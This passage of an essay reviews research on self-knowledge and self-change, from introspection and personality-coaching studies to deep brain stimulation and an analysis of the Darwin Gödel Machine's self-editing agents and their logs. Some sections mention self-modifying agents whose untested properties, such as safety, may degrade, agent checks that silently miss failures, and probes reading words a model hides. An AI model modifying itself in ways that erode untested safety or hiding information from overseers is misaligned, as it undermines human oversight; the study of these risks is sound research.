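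They suggest three kinds of answer that would remove this suspicion. One is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce. A drug that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories might have harmed our ancestors and still benefit us. Stimulants that reduce the need for sleep are harder to justify this way, because sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

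Another possible answer is that evolution favours reproduction, while people also want other things, as their use of contraception shows. Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but that is no reason to want as much of them as we have. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this answer for a drug that improves mathematical ability should be able to say how the drug would have reduced reproductive success, and then decide whether that effect is acceptable. If nobody can think of such an effect, the drug may well have an important effect that nobody has noticed.

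Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait, or not had time to. No organism can grow teeth coated in diamond. The appendix may survive because a smaller one is more prone to infection, so evolution can't get rid of it gradually even if people would be better off without it. Useful mutations also spread slowly. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% to 50% of a population.

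In the break-even calculation, a good answer to why the trait didn't evolve raises the probability that the change will help, and the lack of one lowers it. Neither replaces testing the change. Bostrom and Sandberg present their method as a complement to clinical trials, useful for deciding what to try and for judging whether a promising result might have hidden side effects. Even a good answer doesn't guarantee that the change will help, because the trait may have failed to evolve for more than one reason.

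The main objection to such deference is that evolution produces poor designs. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2014) argue that constraints on unassisted evolution severely limit its ability to give people what they rightly value, including their own survival. In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Buchanan says that opponents of enhancement have a "rosy pre-Darwinian view" of human nature, as if each person were a delicately balanced masterpiece.

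Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, reply that people need not believe evolution is a great engineer for the comparison to be useful. It makes them look for the particular ways in which the comparison fails, which is where they might improve on evolution. This seems a good reply, since the method already allows for the constraints Powell and Buchanan emphasise. The two sides are closer than they first appear, as Powell and Buchanan also find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature and want cautionary rules for genetic modification.

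A harder problem is that the answers may be wrong. People can think up a plausible evolutionary story for almost any trait, just as they can think up a plausible reason for almost any choice, and few of these stories are easy to check. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that the method will sometimes yield several plausible but contradictory stories. They advise weighing the probabilities, looking for more evidence or trying something else if some stories support the change and others don't.

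The method is also only as reliable as the selection that produced the trait. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone put it there. That advice could do harm if an agent applied it to its written instructions. An agent that kept every rule whose purpose it couldn't see would have kept Qwen3-4B's number-word rule, which an experimenter had recently planted and which had not been through any selection.

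## What people do with self-knowledge when they choose or change

People considering a lasting change to themselves usually start by asking why they want it. This helps only if the reasons they think of are the ones that matter to them. Two experiments suggest that looking for reasons can make a choice worse.

### Jams and posters

In the first study in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before giving their ratings, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also made choices that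 agreed less with expert opinion.

But people don't have to share experts' taste in jam, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people judge their own choices a few weeks later. The researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

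Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed the posters, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The researchers telephoned them on average 25 days later (about six months later for the first eight women) and reached 40. They asked whether each woman still had her poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for. They combined the answers into one scale, with 0 as the average for all the women. Those who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. The difference is moderate, but with only 40 women, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

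Wilson and colleagues base their explanation on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people have little access to the causes of their judgements. Someone who likes a Monet may find it hard to say why, notice instead that a haystack is a dull subject, and then adopt the opinion her stated reasons imply. The women who analysed the posters did give about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous ones as for disliking them, although almost nobody in the other group wanted one. The average correlation between their reasons and their ratings was 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think the women's usual taste returned once the posters were at home and nobody was asking for reasons.

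Right after choosing, the women who had analysed their reasons liked their posters at least as much as the other women liked theirs, so asking them then would not have revealed a problem. Similarly, someone who judges a change to herself right after making it may rely on the same passing reasons that led her to make it.

The evidence that these women were less satisfied is stronger than the evidence about why. If they were unhappy because they had taken a humorous poster they didn't really like, those who still took a painting should have been as satisfied as women who took one without analysing it. But they scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the women who hadn't analysed it. The women with humorous posters were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but there were only six of them. Wilson and colleagues accept that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because the women chose which poster to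 take.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks suggest that the students in the jam study may have matched their ratings to their written reasons to look consistent. This is less likely in the poster study, where the experimenter threw the written reasons away, collected the ratings anonymously and left the room while each woman chose. They also point out that most of the students had to taste all five jams before explaining their preferences, so they may have been relying on faded memories. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle the question. The posters stayed in view, so faded memories can't explain those results.

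Both experiments were small enough to need a large direct replication, and neither seems to have had one. The failed replications that Newell and Shanks describe concern a different claim, that people choose better when they are distracted and decide unconsciously. In an early experiment with imaginary cars, 60% of distracted people chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about it. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they decided. Analysing one's reasons may sometimes lead to a worse choice, but this doesn't show that people choose better without thinking.

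Wilson and colleagues don't recommend giving up introspection either. They cite evidence that people who concentrate on how they feel, without trying to explain it, don't change their attitudes in the same way. They also expect little harm when the real reasons are easy to put into words, as with a can opener. This fits the good results Morris and colleagues got with homes and films, where a table already listed everything that could matter. Knowing the subject may help too. Among women who had taken few art courses, average satisfaction was 0.21 without analysis and −0.54 with it, while among those who had taken more it was 0.14 and −0.02. However, the difference between the two drops was not statistically reliable.

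A choice about one's personality is probably more like the posters than the can opener. A shy man wondering whether to become more outgoing can easily list what it would do for his career. He may find it much harder to say what he enjoys about a quiet evening, and so leave it out.

### Predicting how a change will feel

Someone deciding how to change himself also has to guess how he would feel afterwards. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and they have often found that people expect good and bad events to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than those events actually do. This seems to be partly because people concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives, and partly because they underestimate how well they will come to terms with it.

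Some of the apparent error in people's predictions about their feelings may come from how researchers ask their questions. Suppose someone predicts that she will feel terrible if her candidate loses an election. Three weeks after the defeat, a researcher asks how happy she is in general, and she says fairly happy. But she may have meant that she would feel terrible whenever she thought about the election, and she may have been right. To test her prediction fairly, the researcher has to ask about the same feeling both times.

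People also accept an outcome more readily when they can't change it, yet they usually prefer to keep the option. Someone who knows that she can go back may never settle into the new state. This complicates the advice to prefer reversible changes, though being able to undo a mistake is usually worth some dissatisfaction. Contentment after an irreversible change is also weak evidence that the change was a good one, because the person might have become just as content with a worse result.

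Most affective forecasts also assume that the person's dispositions will stay the same. How crowded parties feel to the shy man now is a poor guide to how they would feel if he became outgoing. He could instead ask people who have already made the change, or act outgoing for a few weeks and see how he likes it.

### Changing one's personality on purpose

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (also called negative emotionality). People can change these traits somewhat, sometimes without trying. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (2022) describes a meta-analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatments, in which patients became less neurotic and more extraverted over an average of 24 weeks. Most of this change came in the first few weeks. The treatments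 were meant to relieve mental health problems, so patients did not need to understand their traits correctly for those traits to change.

The largest test of deliberate change used a phone app called PEACH, in which a chatbot coached people twice a day for three months. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) described the plan for a randomised trial, and the results followed in 2021. Each of the 1,523 participants chose one trait to increase or decrease. About a quarter wanted less negative emotionality, a quarter more conscientiousness and a quarter more extraversion.

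Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) write in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* that people who received the coaching reported more change in their chosen trait than people on a waiting list. Friends, relatives and partners of those coached also noticed a change, though a smaller one, and only when the participant had wanted to increase a trait.

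People on the waiting list got the app after only one month, so there was no untreated group for most of the three months or for the later follow-ups, in which the changes seemed to last. Participants also knew what they were supposed to be changing, and someone who has worked on her conscientiousness every day has an obvious reason to believe that it has improved. The reports from friends are therefore more valuable than their small size suggests, although friends may have known about the goal as well.

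Allemand and colleagues then tried to find out what had caused the change. They analysed 679 participants who wanted to become more emotionally stable, conscientious or extraverted. At the end of each week, participants had rated their personality that week and how far they had drawn on their strengths, gained insight into themselves and practised new behaviour. When someone's ratings of these last three rose, their extraversion or emotional stability tended to rise the following week.

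These results can't show whether insight or practice produced the effect, because the ratings of strengths, insight and practice rose and fell together so closely that the researchers had to treat them as one factor. Participants also rated both the supposed cause and its effect, so a cheerful week could have raised all the ratings. More importantly for self-knowledge, the questionnaire measured whether people *felt* they had gained insight, so someone who had just settled on a false explanation of her shyness could have given herself full marks. Many participants also dropped out or never answered, and only 874 of the original 1,523 completed even one weekly questionnaire.

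The psychologist Nathan Hudson and colleagues found more direct evidence for practice. They offered students small weekly challenges suited to the trait they wanted to change, such as saying hello to a stranger. Students who completed more challenges changed more, but accepting a challenge without doing it didn't help. This may partly be because the students who completed more were more motivated, and motivation might produce change in other ways. Even so, students can do challenges like greeting a stranger without knowing why they are shy.

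A smaller randomised trial points the same way. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* (2025) tested an app that helped people identify their values, set specific goals and track their progress, along with online coaching. Sixty people took part, 38 of them with multiple sclerosis, and 44 remained after 12 weeks. Conscientiousness rose considerably in the group with the app, by 0.93 standard deviations, and didn't change in the waiting group. Neuroticism, depression and anxiety stayed the same, which counts a little against the idea that the participants simply felt better about themselves in every way. Identifying one's values is a form of self-examination, but the trial tested it together with the tracking and coaching, so it can't show which of them caused the change.

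The people in these trials seem to have needed to know what they wanted to be like and which behaviour to practise. Nobody has shown that they also needed to understand accurately why they were the way they were. That understanding may matter more when the obvious practice doesn't work, or when a trait has several causes that need different remedies.

### Asking someone who can see the result

Someone who has tried to change could ask her friends whether she has succeeded. The psychologist Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves with their friends' ratings, and checked both against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. Friends were better judges of traits that people badly want to do well on, such as intelligence and creativity. People were better judges of their own anxiety, much of which friends can't see. Friends and the people themselves judged talkativeness about equally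 well.

Observers in the PEACH trial may have noticed only increases because much of what people wanted to decrease was negative emotionality, and a person can worry less without her friends noticing. If so, the participants may have been right about themselves. But wishful thinking would produce the same pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the observers' ratings. Friends are therefore little help to someone who wants to know whether she has become less anxious, though her own judgement is the most likely to be influenced by her hopes.

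### A signal from inside the brain

Doctors who treat severe depression with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a constant electrical current to the brain, face a similar difficulty. When a patient has a bad week, her psychiatrist must decide whether she is relapsing and needs more stimulation, or is merely upset about something, in which case it is better to wait. Psychiatrists usually rely on the Hamilton scale, an interview-based score that a poor night's sleep or a stressful event can change.

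Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a better guide in brain activity. They treated ten patients whose depression had not responded to other treatments, using a device that could also record electrical activity near the electrodes. After 24 weeks, the average Hamilton depression score had fallen from 22.3 to 7.3, and nine patients' scores had dropped by more than half. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the stimulation. An earlier clinical trial of stimulation at this site failed, as *Intraoperative neural signals predict rapid antidepressant effects of deep brain stimulation* notes, though surgeons have since improved how they place the electrodes.

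Six patients had usable recordings. For the five who had improved in the typical way, the researchers labelled the first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and the last four "stable response", then trained a neural network to tell recordings from the two periods apart. The network scored 0.87 on average when tested on a patient left out of the training, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then reduced the pattern it had learned to a single number they could track from week to week.

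A weakness of this training is that the sick weeks came first in all five patients, so the network might have learned to recognise anything that changes in the months after brain surgery. The best evidence against this comes from the sixth patient, who began the period well and then relapsed. A signal that measured only the passing of time would have moved away from the "sick" range. Instead, the signal crossed into that range in week 12, five weeks before the Hamilton scores showed the relapse, and it agreed with those scores in 75% of weeks over the whole period.

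Alagapan and colleagues also checked whether the brain signal changed after a psychiatrist raised the voltage. Over the following week, it moved towards recovery on average, while Hamilton scores showed no consistent change. As another check, they trained separate programs to recognise recovery from each patient's face in videos of the weekly interviews. These programs and the brain signal put the five patients' recoveries in nearly the same order. This agreement is limited support, because the face programs had learned from the same "sick" and "stable" weeks and could have picked up the same changes over time.

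In one patient, the signal indicated recovery well before the Hamilton score did. The researchers checked the separate items on the scale and found that anxiety had kept the score high while the core symptoms of depression had not worsened. The psychiatrist's notes supported this. The signal was meant for cases like this one, but the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the disagreement, and anyone who searches a patient's notes for a reason to trust one measure over another has a good chance of finding one.

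An early check can also be misleading. In all five typical patients, one of the brain rhythms that contributed to the signal was weaker during the first month of stimulation than before it began, and stronger in the last month. Someone who took the early weakening as a sign of successful treatment would have concluded from the later strengthening that the recovered patients were getting worse.

A psychiatrist who uses the brain recording still relies on ratings, because the researchers used them to decide which weeks counted as sick. If the Hamilton scale leaves out something that matters to the patients, the signal probably doesn't reflect it either. But the signal may fluctuate less with passing moods than the ratings do. Nobody used it to guide treatment in this study, and a single relapse can't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Alagapan and colleagues say the finding needs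 to be replicated in other patients before psychiatrists use the signal to help decide when to adjust the stimulation.

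## What the records of self-modifying agents show

Software agents that rewrite themselves can log every diagnosis, edit and test score, so researchers can check whether the diagnoses helped. People who try to change themselves rarely keep such a full record of why they chose a change and what it did.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an agent that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. As long as the proof starts from true assumptions, a false belief about how the machine works can't lead to a bad edit. In practice, nobody can prove such things about an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

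### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment this was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change, so the agent can edit only its scaffolding. The DGM repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
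2. It draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random.
3. A language model reads the log of the failed attempt, along with the results of tests the agent never saw, and writes a diagnosis and a proposed improvement. Its instructions tell it not to propose anything specific to that task.
4. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code, without seeing the failed task.
5. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt 200.
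6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A childless agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. After nine children, the higher-scoring agent has almost lost that advantage.

The diagnoses come from logs and code, so the DGM doesn't introspect. Rong He notes that OpenAI's model o1 wrote them, so a different model explained the failure from the one that had failed. The DGM has a self-model only if we treat the whole system as one agent and count any belief about how it works as a self-model.

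The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects. The best agent solved 50% of them, compared with 20% for the original. The DGM had given itself an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The edits also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% and the best agent 59.5%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that later systems have reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task version of the test, but they used different models, so these scores can't be used to tell which method is better.

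A rising score doesn't show that the diagnoses were right. The edits might have been little better than guesses, with the archive keeping the ones that happened to raise the score.

### Did the edits repair the failures that prompted them?

He tested this using the DGM's public logs. If a diagnosis finds the real cause of a failure, the edit based on it should repair that failure more often than it repairs the agent's other failures. Directedness measures this difference. For an edit prompted by failure $e$, with $F$ the set of all the parent's failures and $Y(t)$ equal to 1 if the child solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, it is

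$$d = Y(e) - \frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{t\in F,\; t\neq e} Y(t)$$

averaged over all the edits.

The test is fair because the DGM draws the failure at random. If it had picked the failures that looked easiest to fix, any general improvement would have repaired them more often than the rest, and useless diagnoses would have looked useful. With a random draw, a child that solves 5 of its parent's 40 failures has a 5 in 40 chance of having solved the one that prompted the edit, unless the diagnosis made a difference. The sum of these chances is the number of repairs to expect from undirected edits. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used similar reasoning in 1943 to ask whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus that attacks them.

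Of the 145 DGM edits in the logs that were suitable for this test, 12 repaired their targets. Undirected edits would have done so 16.4 times on average. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 suitable edits repaired its target. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds, one edit after another, that the edits will repair their targets more often than chance. The gambler would have ended with about 15 cents, and would have needed to reach $20 to meet the usual 5% standard of evidence.

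An edit based on the diagnosis of a failure in one programming language or project was also no better than expected at fixing other failures in the same language or project. The proposals were often generic. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

This does not show that the diagnoses were wrong. He offers a simple model of how much directedness to expect. Suppose an agent has $n$ equally common faults that it is able to edit, which together cause a share $\Pi$ of its failures. When it sees a failure from one of them, it identifies and repairs the right fault with probability $a$, and otherwise it picks one of the $n$ at random. Repairing a fault fixes a share $s$ of the failures it caused. If edits have no other effects, the model reduces to

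$$D = a\,s\,\Pi\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Directedness is zero if the diagnoses are pure guesswork ($a=0$). But it is also zero if there is only one fault to repair, because every edit then repairs that fault, whichever failure the agent saw. It is close to zero if most failures come from something the agent can't edit, such as the model's weights.

About 17% of the failures in the main run showed a recognisable fault in the scaffolding, such as submitting an empty answer. If five faults caused that 17%, and repairing a fault prevented half of the failures it caused, perfect diagnoses would produce a directedness of about 7 percentage points, and diagnoses that were right half the time would produce about 3. The test had a 72% chance of detecting 6 points, so it would probably have detected 7 but could easily have missed 3. The logs are therefore evidence against the claim that the agent's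 diagnoses were usually right and usually led to an effective repair, but not against the claim that they were sometimes right. Some of the other 83% of failures may also have come from faults that the agent could have edited out.

On SWE-bench, the DGM sometimes replaced the random failure with a goal its designers had written, such as to stop submitting empty answers. This gives a rough idea of how much a better diagnosis would have helped. All eight working children with that goal submitted fewer empty answers than their parents. But edits with a designer's goal raised the overall score by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnoses. The evidence that the goals worked is also weaker than it looks, because many attempts produced no working child.

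### How selection can raise the score

A typical edit in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, so the average effect was tiny, but the effects varied a lot. After allowing for noise in the test scores, He estimates that their standard deviation was about 6.4 points. Five successive edits, each one standard deviation better than average, would add 32 points, slightly more than the DGM gained. The DGM can accumulate such edits because children inherit most of their parents' advantages and agents with low scores seldom become parents.

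To see whether this was enough, He simulated the runs with edits whose average effect was zero. The table includes two comparison runs by Zhang and colleagues. In one, the original agent edited all its descendants. The other had no archive, and every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score.

| SWE-bench run | Average effect of an edit, in points | Best score reached | Typical best score in simulation (middle 90% of simulations) |
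|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | +1.1 | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Original agent edits them all | −0.7 | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The simulation took the spread of the effects and several other numbers from the same runs, so it shows that selection among aimless edits would have been enough, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The run without an archive is stronger evidence because it had no selection by score. If the average edit had helped by more than about half a point, 80 attempts should have taken that run well above 23%.

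Zhang and colleagues attributed the gap between 50% and 39% to agents getting better at improving themselves. He found no sign that better agents made better edits, but they did produce more children that worked at all. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working child when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The two rates were almost equal in the first half of the runs (43% and 42%) but were 55% and 23% in the second half.

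Selection could explain this even if agents had no self-knowledge and understood their own code no better than an outsider did. A lineage whose tools handle its own code badly will leave few working children, so the surviving agents will tend to be good at editing code like theirs. The original agent never went through that selection, and the code it had to edit grew less and less like its own.

### Wrong diagnoses and useful edits

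The DGM's logs don't show the true cause of each failure, but in the planted-rule experiment, He knew the cause of many failures because he had planted it. Qwen3-4B usually traced its arithmetic failures to the rounding rule. It attributed its counting failures to not following the rule about writing numbers in words, and it never removed that rule's effect.

The difference may come from what each failure looked like. In one arithmetic case, the model calculated −37 but reported −40, so comparing its answer with the correct one made the rounding easy to spot. "Five" and "5" are the same number, so a model that treats them as the same answer has to look for some other mistake.

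Even so, seeing a failure had a clear effect on the rewrites. Of the 28 rewrites that followed a failure, 61% fixed the failure the model had seen, while the average repair rate for the other failures was 24%. These rewrites raised the average score by 5.4 points, whereas four rewrites made without any information about failures lowered it by 12.4 points.

Some repairs didn't depend on finding the cause. Nine of the 18 rewrites prompted by a rule's damage repaired the question shown, and at most six of those nine concerned rounding. So at least three rewrites repaired a counting or coloured-object question while the number-word rule kept spoiling most of the others. An agent that retested only the question it was shown would have counted these as successes.

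He also ran the experiment without the planted rules, starting from short instructions that already scored 79%. The rewrites still fixed the failed question the model was shown about twice as often as the other failures (52% versus 27%), but the score fell by 19 points on average. With no bad rule to correct, the model usually rewrote everything, including a line that set the answer format and told it to keep its reasoning short. Rewrites that kept this line lost 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26. Many of the broken answers were in the wrong format or ran out of space, but the loss was still 9.8 points with more lenient marking and more space.

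An edit can fix the failure that prompted it and still leave the agent worse off. An agent that carelessly changes a general instruction to avoid a trap in one question can gain that answer and lose dozens of others.

The counts of right and wrong diagnoses call for some caution. The paper contradicts itself about who made them, naming an AI assistant in the main text and He himself in the authorship statement. It does publish the diagnoses, so others can check them. This analysis is also a preprint by a single author, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* was a 2026 ICLR conference paper.

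### A second study with the failure held fixed

A second study by He, with a plan written in advance, kept the failure fixed and varied what the model saw before rewriting its instructions. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a different one of the same kind. The uncertainty range is wide, about 9 to 32 points, but excludes zero. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the gain was 6.7 points, which could have been chance.

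This time the models couldn't edit the line about the answer format, and their rewrites did much less damage. But no method improved Qwen's ordinary instructions on new questions. Almost all of Qwen's gains came from undoing a planted rounding rule, the only one of ten candidate bad rules that did enough damage to use. Both models didn't follow rules that contradicted what they had learned, such as one that treated a week as six days.

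Knowing where the fault lay helped a lot. When Qwen saw an unrelated failure but could edit only the arithmetic instructions, its rewrites fixed 65% of the new questions that the rounding rule had made it get wrong, compared with 8% when it saw the same failure and could rewrite everything.

Repeated testing made the choice of method matter less. Qwen made eight edits in a row, each prompted by a random failure and kept only if the score on separate questions didn't drop. Rewriting everything gained 14.5 points, and editing one part at a time gained 13.3. GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, gained 14.4. All three methods raised the score by removing the rounding rule.

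Other evidence also suggests that feedback can help for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Some methods use written criticism to rewrite a prompt. Their designers call this criticism a "textual gradient" because it is supposed to show how to change the prompt, as a mathematical gradient shows how to change a model's weights. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that these methods often work but that the analogy doesn't explain why. The team attributed the gains to generic advice and the testing of candidate prompts. According to He, the methods worked about as well with deliberately wrong labels.

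### Can newer models read their logs better?

The DGM used models from 2024, and the planted-rule experiments used models with about four billion parameters. Stronger models are better at reading logs but still unreliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models to find the step that had caused a group of agents to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found it in 51% of short logs, which averaged nine steps. In long logs, which averaged 29 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol found it 25% of the time and Claude Opus 5 found it 36% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but the percentages suggest there were only 28 long logs, too few to rank the models.

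*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named the right kind of failure 18% to 21% of the time when they simply read a log, and 42% to 46% of the time when they used a structured method.

Part of the difficulty is that the DGM bases each diagnosis on a single failure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that one failed run mixes random slips with lasting faults, and that an agent that sees only that run can't tell them apart. It may then add a rule to prevent an error that wouldn't have happened again. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across many agents before it examines the parent's own code.

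*CARE* (2026) goes further by running experiments. Its system for customer-service agents replays a failure while changing one component at a time, such as the model, the instructions or a tool, and records the cause as unknown if it can't isolate one. Qwen3-4B could have run a similar test by answering a counting question again without the number-word rule. It would usually have written "5" instead of "five", and the test would not have required any insight into why it had written the word.

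The failure may also have a cause outside the agent. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) audited 74 tasks that agents often failed and found problems with the test in all 74, but a fault in the agent in only 35. These figures don't apply to the test as a whole, because Hu chose tasks with frequent failures. An agent asked to diagnose its failures on the other 39 would have been looking for a fault in itself that may not have existed.

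### Checks that don't notice a failure

An agent can repair itself only if it gets some sign that it has failed. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program and then leave it to run alone. The agents improved their programs over many trials. In some versions of the task, their instructions also required them to list the assumptions behind the program's rules and write a check for each. This list is a kind of self-model because it describes what the program's success depends on.

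The researchers then changed the environment while keeping the task possible, and counted a failure whenever a program scored less than half as much as usual. For programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the table shows the share of failures that set off no alarm. The simple rule raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the agent's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
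|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Running an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from apps) | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached any, and rescues fell to zero. The check raised no alarm because it had nothing to test. It tested one mechanism the program relied on, but not whether the program was still rescuing anyone.

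Codex could usually repair the failures that nothing had reported. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include failures in programs that had no checks.

When a paragraph was added to the instructions telling Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of missed failures in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues were still happening. Cao and colleagues had predicted that Codex would go on missing failures. So Codex could already write good checks, but the original process kept whichever version did the task best and never tested the checks. With the same paragraph, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

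These percentages are uncertain because a few changes to the environment caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. When the researchers pooled all the programs written under the original instructions, only AppWorld's figure was clearly above half. This study is also a preprint, though it used much newer models than the DGM did.

### What selection can and can't replace

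If selection can produce most of the DGM's gains, an agent can get better at something without understanding why it was bad at it. As in the earlier break-even calculation, a good test would make up for poor diagnoses. Improving this way requires many attempts, a quick way to score them and the freedom to discard the bad ones. One run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A person who tried each change to her habits for a month would need almost seven years to make 80 attempts, and she couldn't go back to an earlier copy of herself when one went wrong.

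Selection also protects only the abilities that the test measures. An edit that breaks 6 of 58 tested tasks probably breaks some untested abilities too, and the archive can't filter out that damage. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's behaviour worse over successive generations. They did find that the best SWE-bench agent also improved on a test in other programming languages, from 14.2% to 28.9%. This suggests that its coding gains were general, but it is little evidence about abilities unrelated to coding. The silent checks in Seaquest involved one such untested ability, since nothing in the process had ever rewarded the agent for noticing a failure.

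An agent that improves by selection does not necessarily get better at improving itself. The DGM was designed on the assumption that it would, because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but in the main run the average gain from an edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Some decline is expected as the easier failures run out. But if the diagnoses don't improve along with the score, a better agent still has to find its next good edit mostly by trying many.

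## Reading a model's internal states from outside

A log records what an agent did, but often not why. When the agent runs on a language model, the cause may lie in the model's activations. Anyone running the model can record these activations, but the model's own reports of them are unreliable. Researchers have built several kinds of interpretability tool to read them. If such a tool is more accurate than the agent's own account, the agent could use it for the diagnosis instead.

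### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is trained to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether the text is in French. It can't reveal anything its designer didn't think to look for, and it may rely on something that only correlates with that property. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes to tell which of five secret words a model was hiding. The probes were nearly perfect, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But the training and test examples came from the same few models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word.

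A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It takes in an activation $h$ and expresses it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Training finds dictionary vectors $d_j$, called features, that bring the sum close to $h$ even though almost all of the numbers $f_j$ are zero. A person or another model then names each feature from the texts on which it is most active. Training doesn't require the features to mean anything, though many do.

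A feature's name describes when the feature is active, which doesn't show that the model uses it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a very old and tiny model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Some features were strongly active only when one particular name was the answer. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7, when its average preference for the right name was 3.7. After Munigety removed 15 of these features together, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences. The features most specific to one name tended to have the least effect. This is one independent researcher's preprint, but it shows how a diagnosis based on a feature's name could be wrong.

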